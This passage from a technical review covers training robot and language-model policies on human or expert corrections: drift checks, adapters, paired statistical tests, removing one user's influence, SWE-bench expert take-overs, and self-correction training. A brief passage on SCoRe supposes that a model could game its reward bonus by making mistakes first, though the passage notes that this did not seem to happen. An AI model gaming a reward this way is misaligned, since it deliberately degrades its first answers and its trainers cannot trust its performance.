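| ROVE | Hesitant or clumsy stretches | Labels from a learned value function | Yes |

None of these studies compares the four methods, and their tasks and robots differ too much to rank the methods by success rate. The source of the error is a better basis for choosing one. A team whose operators struggle at takeover has more reason to try ROVE's approach, while a team with shaky but well-timed corrections could start with CLIC. None of the four fully resolves disagreements between operators over strategy.

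### Protecting what already worked

The simplest protection against drift is to keep the original demonstrations in every training batch. Continual-learning results from Zhu, Hong and colleagues show that this can matter a lot. If the demonstrations are no longer available, runs the base policy completed successfully without help can partly replace them, as in the FlowCorrect comparison.

A second option is to penalise changes in the policy's actions. For a policy that outputs a single action, the loss could be

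imitation loss on the corrections + β · average of ‖π₁(s) − π₀(s)‖²,

where π₀ is the base policy, π₁ is the new one, and the average runs over stored states that the corrections were not meant to change. For a policy that outputs probabilities, KL divergence can replace the squared distance. The method needs recorded observations but no human actions for them, since the base policy supplies the targets.

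Applying the penalty in states the operator corrected weakens the correction. Suppose the base policy's action is 0 mm and the operator corrects it to 20 mm. If β is 1, the best compromise is 10 mm, so the policy learns half the correction. Restricting the penalty to other states avoids this, but it also preserves any mistakes the base policy makes there. There is little evidence for penalties in correction learning. BEE includes a penalty for departing from the action the frozen policy proposes, but the study doesn't test how much it contributes.

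The third option is to freeze the base policy and add a small trainable part, called an adapter. Welte and colleagues did this with a policy that turns random noise into an action chunk over several steps. At each step, their adapter adds to the velocity that moves the noise towards an action. The target velocity is the remaining distance to the corrected action divided by the remaining time. The whole process lasts one unit of time, so if the action is still 1 cm off halfway through, the target is 2 cm per unit.

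An adapter can still change the robot's behaviour in every situation, so a second small network acts as a gate. It learns to open when the operator corrected any of the next 14 actions, and to stay closed otherwise. When the gate is closed, the robot runs the base policy unchanged. The table gives average success over the four tasks.

| Policy | 30 positions per task | Corrected cases within the demonstrated area | Corrected cases outside the demonstrated conditions |
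|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 49.8% | 3.3% | 0% |
| Adapter with gate | 65.0% | 85.8% | 77.5% |
| Adapter without gate | 54.2% | 69.2% | 75.0% |
| Adapter without unaided successes | 55.8% | 80.0% | 87.5% |
| Whole policy retrained | 57.5% | 90.8% | 95.0% |
| Whole policy retrained without unaided successes | 36.7% | 90.8% | 87.5% |

Full retraining fixed the corrected cases more reliably, but the adapter did better over the whole grid. Judging by the grid percentages, each policy probably made one attempt per position, or 120 in total. The adapter would then have 78 successes to full retraining's 69, a difference that could be chance. The gain from the gate is also uncertain, at about 1.7 standard errors if the attempts are independent.

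The adapter performed poorly when nearby cases needed different corrections. In the pick-and-place task, it succeeded in only three of ten attempts at one position because it tended to apply the correction for a neighbouring position. In the pouring task, it also did poorly when the cup was shorter rather than in a new position, succeeding in two of ten attempts. A gate limits where a correction applies, but it can't determine which of two corrections to use when the same small adapter has to represent both.

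### What 20 test attempts can show

Many of the studies in this field test a policy 20 times per task. Suppose it succeeds 14 times, or 70%. A common way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval,

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed success rate, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.7 and n = 20, it runs from about 48% to 85%. The policy could fail about half the time or be quite dependable. With 140 successes in 200 attempts, the interval narrows to between 63% and 76%.

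Testing both policies from the same starting positions can give more information from the same number of attempts. Suppose the base policy succeeds from 8 of 20 positions and the new one from 14. If each policy had been tested from a separate set of positions, Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of about 0.11, so a gap this large could easily arise by chance.

With paired positions, only those where one policy succeeds and the other fails count towards the comparison. If the base policy solves 8 positions and the new policy solves the same 8 plus 6 more, the new policy does better in all six positions where the results differ. If neither policy were better, the chance of all six differences going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. The new policy would also total 14 if it solved 10 new positions but failed on half of the original 8, but the p-value would then be about 0.18.

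In the FlowCorrect experiment, the average number of successful positions rose from about 60 to 78 out of 120. With those totals, the policy could have failed at anywhere from 0 to 42 positions where it had previously succeeded. Showing that a policy improved without regression therefore requires counting the individual cases that changed from success to failure.

Pairing can't remove all the randomness from tests on a real robot. Nobody can place a mug in exactly the same spot twice, and a generative policy may choose different actions even from identical starting conditions. Pairing also doesn't account for variation in training. Retraining with a new random seed can change the result, so a team should test more than one trained copy if it has the resources.

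### Looking for drift

The most direct check for drift is to run the new policy on cases that the base policy solved. These cases should be chosen carefully, because a single success may have been luck. Suppose the base policy has a 70% chance of success from each of 20 positions and solves 14 of them. If the same policy tries those 14 again, it will solve only about ten. A new policy that solved ten would therefore seem to have lost four cases, even if it were as good as the base policy.

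Running the base policy again alongside the new one avoids this mistake. Another option is to select positions where the base policy has succeeded several times in a row. Even if the new policy succeeds in all 20 such cases, its true failure rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

Scoring each stage separately can reveal a loss that doesn't show in the overall success rate. Suppose a mug-hanging policy grasps the mug in 95% of attempts, carries it safely in 95% of those, and hangs it in 66% of the attempts that get that far. Its overall success rate is 60%. After corrections at the rack, the hanging rate rises to 90%, but the policy now grasps the mug in only 80% of attempts. Overall success still rises to 68%, so someone who looked only at that number would conclude that the corrections had worked and might miss an easily repaired fault in the grasp.

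Measuring the average distance between the old and new policies' actions takes only a few hundred stored observations from the base policy's successful attempts, and no robot time. For a generative policy, both versions should start from the same random noise, because otherwise part of the distance comes from differences in the noise.

The average change can be small even when a few actions have changed a lot. If 95% of the actions are unchanged and 5% have moved by 8 mm, the average is only 0.4 mm. The largest changes and the stages where they occur are worth inspecting separately.

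It also helps to know how much the actions differ when nothing important has changed. In *Who Taught the Robot That?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) repeated the same simulated deployment with different random seeds and measured the distance between the resulting policies, which they call the noise floor. A similar comparison could separate drift caused by corrections from the ordinary effects of retraining.

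Over several rounds, operators should also record the size of each correction, the share of time they were in control, and the stage at which they stepped in. Growing corrections could be an early sign that drift is self-reinforcing. They could also result from a change in the operator's standards, so they are a reason to investigate but don't measure drift.

Counting corrections may not reveal a change in how people intervene. In Pathak and Krishna's simulations, removing one person from the deployment changed where and why the others intervened, but not how many corrections they gave.

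### Removing one person's corrections

If the checks trace a problem to one person's corrections, or if someone withdraws consent, deleting that person's data and retraining may not remove all of their influence. Other people may have corrected the robot after it had learned from the deleted corrections, so some of that influence could remain in the other people's data.

Pathak and Krishna tested this on a simulated delivery task and a simulated three-jointed arm. Three scripted users took turns correcting the robot, each for four sessions. After every session, the policy trained for 200 steps, with half of each batch from the current session, a quarter from earlier sessions and a quarter from the original demonstrations. As a benchmark for successful removal, the researchers reran the entire deployment without one user and measured how close each removal method came to the resulting policy.

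For take-over corrections, the other users' data was a small part of the problem. When the researchers deleted the user's data and retrained on the rest in one pass, the delivery policy ended up 1.30 noise floors from the goal. The distance was the same when they repeated the experiment with every user correcting the original base policy, so that no user's corrections could depend on another's. On the arm, removing this dependence reduced the error by only 26%.

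The main cause was losing the original training order. When the researchers repeated the remaining sessions in that order, the policy came as close to the goal as random variation in training allowed. Shuffling the same sessions moved it further away. One-pass retraining also favoured the user who had corrected first in each round, whichever user they removed.

With nudges, the other users' corrections do carry a substantial part of the removed person's influence. Suppose a wall has a low gap at −1 and a high gap at +1. User A has taught the robot to aim for the low one, and user B prefers the high one. If B's nudge moves the action 30% of the way towards B's choice, the recorded action is

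0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × (+1) = −0.4.

If A had never taken part, the robot might have aimed for 0, and the same nudge from B would have produced +0.3. Deleting A's data leaves B's −0.4 in the dataset, which still points towards the gap A preferred.

Repeating the sessions in order was no longer enough at this nudge strength. The policies ended 1.50 noise floors from the goal on the delivery task and 1.69 on the arm. Replacing B's recorded actions with ones based on B's true preference removed some of A's habits but barely reduced the overall distance. The remaining difference came from the situations in which B had made corrections. Without A, the robot would have reached other situations, and nobody had recorded what B would have done in those.

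This is a disadvantage of delta corrections, which did better than take-overs in Xu and colleagues' contact tasks. But the simulated nudges trained a policy that changed after every session. With a single batch of adjustments to a frozen base policy, one person has less opportunity to influence another.

Corrections stored in a single adapter are easy to undo all at once, because switching off the adapter restores the base policy. Removing only one person's corrections is harder. When Pathak and Krishna gave each user a separate adapter and deleted one, success on the arm task fell from 76% to 2%, because each adapter had been trained with the others active and depended on them.

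Continuing to train with the remaining users removed most of a harmful user's habits, but not always all of them. In one test, a preference for the wrong gap, measured as the extra share of trips through it, fell from 0.66 to 0.18 after two more rounds and was still about 0.10 after eight. That user's corrections were still in the training data, and deleting them lowered the final figure to 0.01. Deletion is therefore useful here, even though it doesn't reproduce the policy that would have existed without that user.

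The effects in this study are small compared with the variation between training runs, and real people are less consistent than scripted users. Still, the results give a practical reason to record the order of the sessions, the random seeds and the number of training steps, as well as who supplied each correction. An operator needs all of this to repeat the training.

Such a log can help to find one clearly harmful contributor. With three users, the harmful one could be identified from the log in 85% to 95% of runs. With six users who had ordinary differences in preference, using the log to rank their influence worked no better than counting their corrections. The log also contains personal data. If someone wants their data removed, the operator has to retrain without it, then delete that person's log entries and any saved policies trained on them.

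## Corrections to language-model agents

In each turn, a language-model agent writes some reasoning and a command. A program runs the command and adds the output to a transcript, which the model reads before its next turn. The model is the policy, and its actions are the text it writes. A person or a stronger model can correct the agent by taking over partway through a task or by editing what it wrote.

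The agent's own writing is part of the state it acts on. If in turn 3 it attributes a bug to the wrong file, every later turn starts from a transcript that contains that error.

### When a correction is unlikely text

A language model gives each token (a word or part of a word) a probability p based on the text before it. Supervised fine-tuning, which is behaviour cloning for text, minimises the sum of −ln p over the tokens of the correction, so the least likely tokens add the most to the sum.

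Suppose a correction has 50 tokens. Five name the right file, and the model gave each a probability of 0.02. The other 45 are phrasing. If the phrasing is close to the model's own, with a probability of 0.9 per token, the file name accounts for about 80% of the loss. If a person wrote the correction in their own style and the phrasing tokens each have a probability of 0.2, the file name accounts for only 21%, and training mostly teaches the model to write like that person. Shenfeld and colleagues found that training on answers far from a model's own causes more forgetting, which suggests that corrections written in a person's own style would also cause more drift.

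A correction can also depend on something the model doesn't know. An engineer who changed a file last week may open it at once, but nothing in the transcript explains the choice, so the model can only learn to guess. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) gives the example of people who asked an agent to buy toothpaste and often didn't mention a brand until they saw the agent act against their preference. A recording of the person switching brands looks like a correction, but the agent had no way to know which brand they wanted.

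### An expert finishes what the student started

The closest test of take-over corrections in this setting comes from Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*. A weaker model, the student, starts fixing a software bug, and a stronger model, the expert, takes over and finishes. No person supplied any of the corrections. The method works as follows:

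1. Software picks the turn for the switch at random, with equal chances from 0 to 30.
2. The student works until that turn. If it submits a solution first, the researchers discard the attempt.
3. The expert receives the transcript and continues until it submits a solution or runs out of turns.
4. Unit tests check the solution, and only attempts that pass go into the training data.
5. The student trains on the expert's turns. The student's own turns remain as context, but the loss ignores them.

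The random switch exposes the expert to many of the situations the student gets into. In one attempt, the student spent 29 turns reading the same three files in pieces without finding the bug. The expert read the rest of one file and found code that accepted a single string where the user had supplied a list. It then wrote a script to reproduce the error and fixed the bug.

When the expert takes over from the student, software rewrites the student's earlier tool calls in the expert's format, and the expert isn't told that another model made them. Before training, the software converts everything to the student's format. These conversions remove some superficial differences between the two models, much as a motorised replica arm starts the operator from the robot's pose, but they don't change the expert's wording.

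DAgger would instead ask the expert for one action at each of the student's turns. Lauffer argues against this in *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections* because unit tests can't evaluate a single action in the middle of a task, and the expert would have to reprocess the transcript at every turn. Letting the expert finish the task solves both problems but gives up DAgger's theoretical guarantee.

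### How far the student strays from the expert

Lauffer and colleagues also measured how the student's transcripts diverge from the expert's. They ran each model 50 times on ten problems and used an embedding model to turn the transcript up to each turn into a list of 4,096 numbers. Transcripts with similar content get similar numbers. For each turn, they fitted Gaussian distributions to groups of ten embeddings from each model and calculated the Fréchet distance between them. In one dimension, this is

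(μ_S − μ_E)² + (σ_S − σ_E)²,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for the student (S) and the expert (E). If the means are 3 apart and the standard deviations are 1 and 2, the distance is 9 + 1 = 10.

The distance between the students and the expert dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and then rose more slowly. The students diverged even though they had already trained on the expert's demonstrations. Two sets of the expert's own attempts stayed close together throughout, so ordinary variation between attempts was not the main cause.

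Ten transcripts are very few for estimating a spread in 4,096 dimensions, so the measure is crude. It also changes with wording, so it can't distinguish a student in a different situation from one that describes the same situation differently. It compares the student with the expert, so it doesn't measure drift from the base policy.

### What the corrections added

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, Lauffer and colleagues report relative gains of 14% over ordinary imitation for a 7-billion-parameter model and 13% for a 32-billion-parameter model. The table shows results for the larger model, whose expert was Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

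| Further training data | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 2,000 expert demonstrations | 34.4% |
| 3,000 expert demonstrations | 36.0% |
| 961 demonstrations and 961 corrected attempts | 39.0% |
| 2,000 demonstrations and 961 corrected attempts | 40.0% |

The 13% matches the relative rise from 34.4% to 39.0%, which is 23 more issues out of 500. That is about 1.5 standard errors if the two results are independent, though comparing the models issue by issue could be more precise. The smaller model reached 20.8%, so its 14% relative gain is only about 2.5 percentage points.

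An earlier model, SWE-smith-LM-32B, matches the best corrected model if one uses the 40.2% its developers reported, but falls below it if one uses the 36.4% that Lauffer and colleagues measured. The lower figure is probably fairer here, because their own model, trained on about the same number of demonstrations, scored 36.0% in the same tests.

The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that OpenAI later audited 138 of the benchmark's problems that models often failed. OpenAI found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that reject correct solutions, and that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. The comparison between the two training methods is more trustworthy than the absolute scores, because both methods started from the same student and faulty tests lower every model's scores. But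 a gap of 23 issues is small for a benchmark in which at least 82 problems have faulty tests.

### Which turns and attempts to leave out

The larger model needed the student's turns left out of the loss. With them included, it solved 31.8% of the issues, barely more than before training. Leaving them out made no difference for the smaller model. The larger model's result supports the advice in robotics to discard what the policy did just before a take-over.

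Attempts that passed the unit tests could still be poor training examples. The researchers removed those in which the agent took the same action three times in a row or read files at least 20 times in a row. This filter removed only 3.6% of the larger model's data, but the model scored 40.0% with it and 36.4% without it. For the smaller model, the filter removed 8.5% of the data. That model solved 13.3% of issues on a related benchmark before training, 17% after training with the filter, and 11% after training without it.

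Training only on the student's own successful attempts barely helped the smaller model and severely damaged the larger one, even after filtering. In Welte and colleagues' robot experiment, unaided successes helped preserve old behaviour, but they accompanied human corrections, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Together, they still suggest that a team should test this practice before using it with a language model.

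The exact time of the switch may not matter much. Training on switches in turns 0–6, 7–15 and 16–30 gave scores of 31.0%, 32.4% and 32.6%, respectively. Lauffer and colleagues conclude that later switches help more, but the highest and lowest scores differ by eight issues, and all three are close to the untrained student's 31.2%.

It is also unclear whether the corrections taught the student to escape from loops. GPT-5 classified the failed attempts. Among those in which the agent never submitted a solution, it judged that the agent was stuck in a loop in 58.0% for the original student, 53.7% for the best corrected model, and 50.0% for the model trained on 3,000 demonstrations.

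Later work supports the general approach. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) mixes turns from a student and a teacher within each attempt. It reports that this works better on software tasks than supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores what the student writes. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) studies how best to use a limited number of teacher tokens. In both papers, the teachers are also models rather than humans.

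### Why copying corrections did not teach self-correction

A model might instead learn to correct itself. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had Gemini 1.5 Flash answer mathematics problems twice. Before the second attempt, they told the model that its first answer might contain an error, but not whether it did.

"Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning" first tests supervised training on corrections made from the model's own answers. One dataset, STaR, kept attempts in which the model had successfully revised a wrong answer. Another paired wrong answers with right ones to the same problem. Neither worked well, so the paper introduces SCoRe, a reinforcement learning method.

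| Training | Right first time | Right second time | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Successful revisions (STaR) | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Wrong–right pairs | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Wrong–right and right–right pairs | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Training on pairs of answers mostly taught the model not to change right answers. When the training data also included pairs in which both answers were right, the model never changed a wrong answer to a right one or a right answer to a wrong one. It gave its best answer first and then made few or no edits, which the paper calls "behaviour collapse".

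The other cause was that the model's mistakes changed during training. It became better at correcting a fixed set of first answers from the original model, but worse at correcting its own new ones. The same gap appeared on programming problems. Training on pairs raised success at repairing another model's faulty programs from 47.3% to 59.8%, close to SCoRe's 60.6%. But when the pair-trained model revised its own programs, its success rate fell from 56.1% to 54.3%, while SCoRe's rose from 52.4% to 64.6%.

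SCoRe trains on fresh attempts by the current model. In the first stage, it rewards right second answers and uses a KL penalty to keep first answers close to the base model's. In the second stage, it rewards both answers and gives the second a bonus of

α · (r₂ − r₁),

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With α = 2, changing a wrong answer to a right one earns a bonus of 2, and the reverse costs 2. In total, a wrong answer followed by a right one then earns 3, while two right answers earn only 2. As with the bonus for human help in Q-OIL, a model could in principle profit from making mistakes first. That doesn't seem to have happened, since first-attempt accuracy rose from 52.6% to 60.0%.

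Lauffer and colleagues did get gains from supervised training, but on an easier kind of correction. A software agent receives error messages and test results, while Kumar and colleagues' model had to find its mistakes without outside information. Shifting mistakes are still a problem for software agents, because as the student learns, its recorded turns become less typical of its current behavior. Lauffer and colleagues suggest collecting new corrections in several rounds.

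A more recent comparison also favours reinforcement learning. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to correct or retract false claims. Small classifiers called probes used the model's internal activity to flag doubtful claims, and the model then chose how to handle each one. Supervised training on corrections and retractions reduced false claims by 9.6% overall, compared with 31% for reinforcement learning. The supervised result comes from a single run, but it shows some benefit from copying corrections.

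### Corrections inserted while the model writes

Prasad and colleagues also inserted the corrections into the answer and let the model continue from there. They did this while the model was running rather than training it on the corrections, but it shows how a model reacts to text it would not have written at that point. They had not trained the model to continue after such insertions, and each one pushed it slightly outside its usual distribution.

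After a correction, the model sometimes continued as if someone else had written it, referring to a "you" who had stepped in. This was more common early in the project, when the researchers wrote the corrections themselves, and they no longer see it. They give no counts, but the pattern fits the idea that corrections written by a person differ more from the model's own wording.

In rare cases, an earlier version of the system got stuck in a loop of corrections, at least partly because the monitoring software flagged text again immediately after each insertion. Adding line breaks after the corrections stopped the loops.

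In about 3% of answers, the model still went on contradicting itself after a false correction early in the answer contradicted the premise of the question. In an answer about the US court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the model inserted a claim that it didn't know the case, then alternated between discussing the case and retracting what it had said.

The insertions still helped on average. The full system reduced false claims by 58%, and 35 of those percentage points came from fewer false claims in answers with inserted corrections. A correction can therefore improve the text that follows it even if its wording is unusual.

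The study also gives a rough measure of drift in text. After reinforcement learning, the average KL divergence from the base model, measured on the base model's answers, was 0.0127 per token in true claims and 0.0166 in false ones, so it was only about 30% higher where a change was wanted. The trained model's scores on ten standard benchmarks stayed close to the base model's, dropping by two points at most, so this drift seems to have done little harm.

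### Learning from people's edits

People who use writing and coding assistants often edit the output, which produces corrections without extra effort. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to train on these edits. A model can learn to copy the edited text, to prefer it to the original draft, or to reduce how much users edit.

Training a model to copy users' edits works poorly if users fix only part of what they dislike. Let γ be the smallest chance that a user turns a draft into the ideal response. Under Misra and colleagues' assumptions, up to a fraction 1 − γ of the gap between the drafts and the ideal can remain after editing. That limit is 10% for γ = 0.9 and 90% for γ = 0.1, and training on more edits of the same kind doesn't remove the remaining gap. Training the model to prefer edits to drafts assumes only that the edits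 tend to be improvements.

They tested this with a language model as the user. It edited summaries and emails to fit a hidden list of preferences, applying either the whole list or a random part of it. The table shows how much a user applying the whole list then had to edit the trained models' responses, relative to the length of the response (lower is better).

| Training method | Summaries, full edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, full edits | Emails, partial edits |
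|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Copy the edit | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Prefer the edit to the draft | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both at once | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Try all three models and favour the best | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Copying hardly improved the summaries when the edits were partial, as the theory predicts. Combining the two methods worked best for summaries, but for emails it was no better than learning preferences alone. The researchers leave a study with real people to future work, so these results are limited evidence about human wording or inconsistency.

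An edit resembles a delta correction because the person changes part of the model's draft. Edited text is therefore probably closer to the model's style than text written from scratch. But the words the person leaves unchanged may be ones they only tolerate, like the robot's share of a nudge in Pathak and Krishna's simulations.

### Human take-overs, and what carries over from robots

Few published experiments seem to train a software agent on human take-overs, but several studies examine how people help agents during a task. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites research in which agents with human help performed better than agents working alone. This shows that help is useful during the task, but not that training on it improves the agent. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) observes that coding agents rarely learn from earlier interactions and proposes turning people's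 interventions into reusable skills.

In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, people intervened when an agent chose the wrong item, acted too early or kept repeating an action, much as robot operators step in when progress stalls. They also stepped in to get past captchas and awkward menus, or to add a preference they hadn't mentioned. A dataset of take-overs should record the reason for each one, because only some correct a mistake the agent could have avoided.

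Three findings from robotics also have support in software tasks, at least when a model supplies the corrections. Small differences grow over a long task, corrections made in situations the learner itself reached can help more than the same amount of extra demonstrations, and mixing corrections with demonstrations works better than using either alone. The learners in those experiments had already trained on Claude's demonstrations, so the expert's style was fairly close to what they had trained on. A person's corrections may be harder to learn from.

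Other parallels with robotics are only plausible. A person who takes over a coding agent may type a command and abandon it, or open several files before working out what the agent has done, much as a robot operator may jerk the arm when taking over. Engineers may also differ in whether they write a test before or after changing the code, and a model trained on both might switch between the two. The instructions given to robot operators, such as agreeing on one strategy and watching a few unassisted attempts first, would be easy to try here.

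A team could also check how likely each correction is under the base model before training on it. If the explanation around a command is unlikely, the team could rewrite it in the model's usual style and leave the command unchanged. If the command depends on missing knowledge, the team needs to add the search that would have uncovered it to the record, or add the missing fact to the instruction. Low probability alone is not a reason to discard a correction, because the words that fix the mistake are words the model was unlikely to write.
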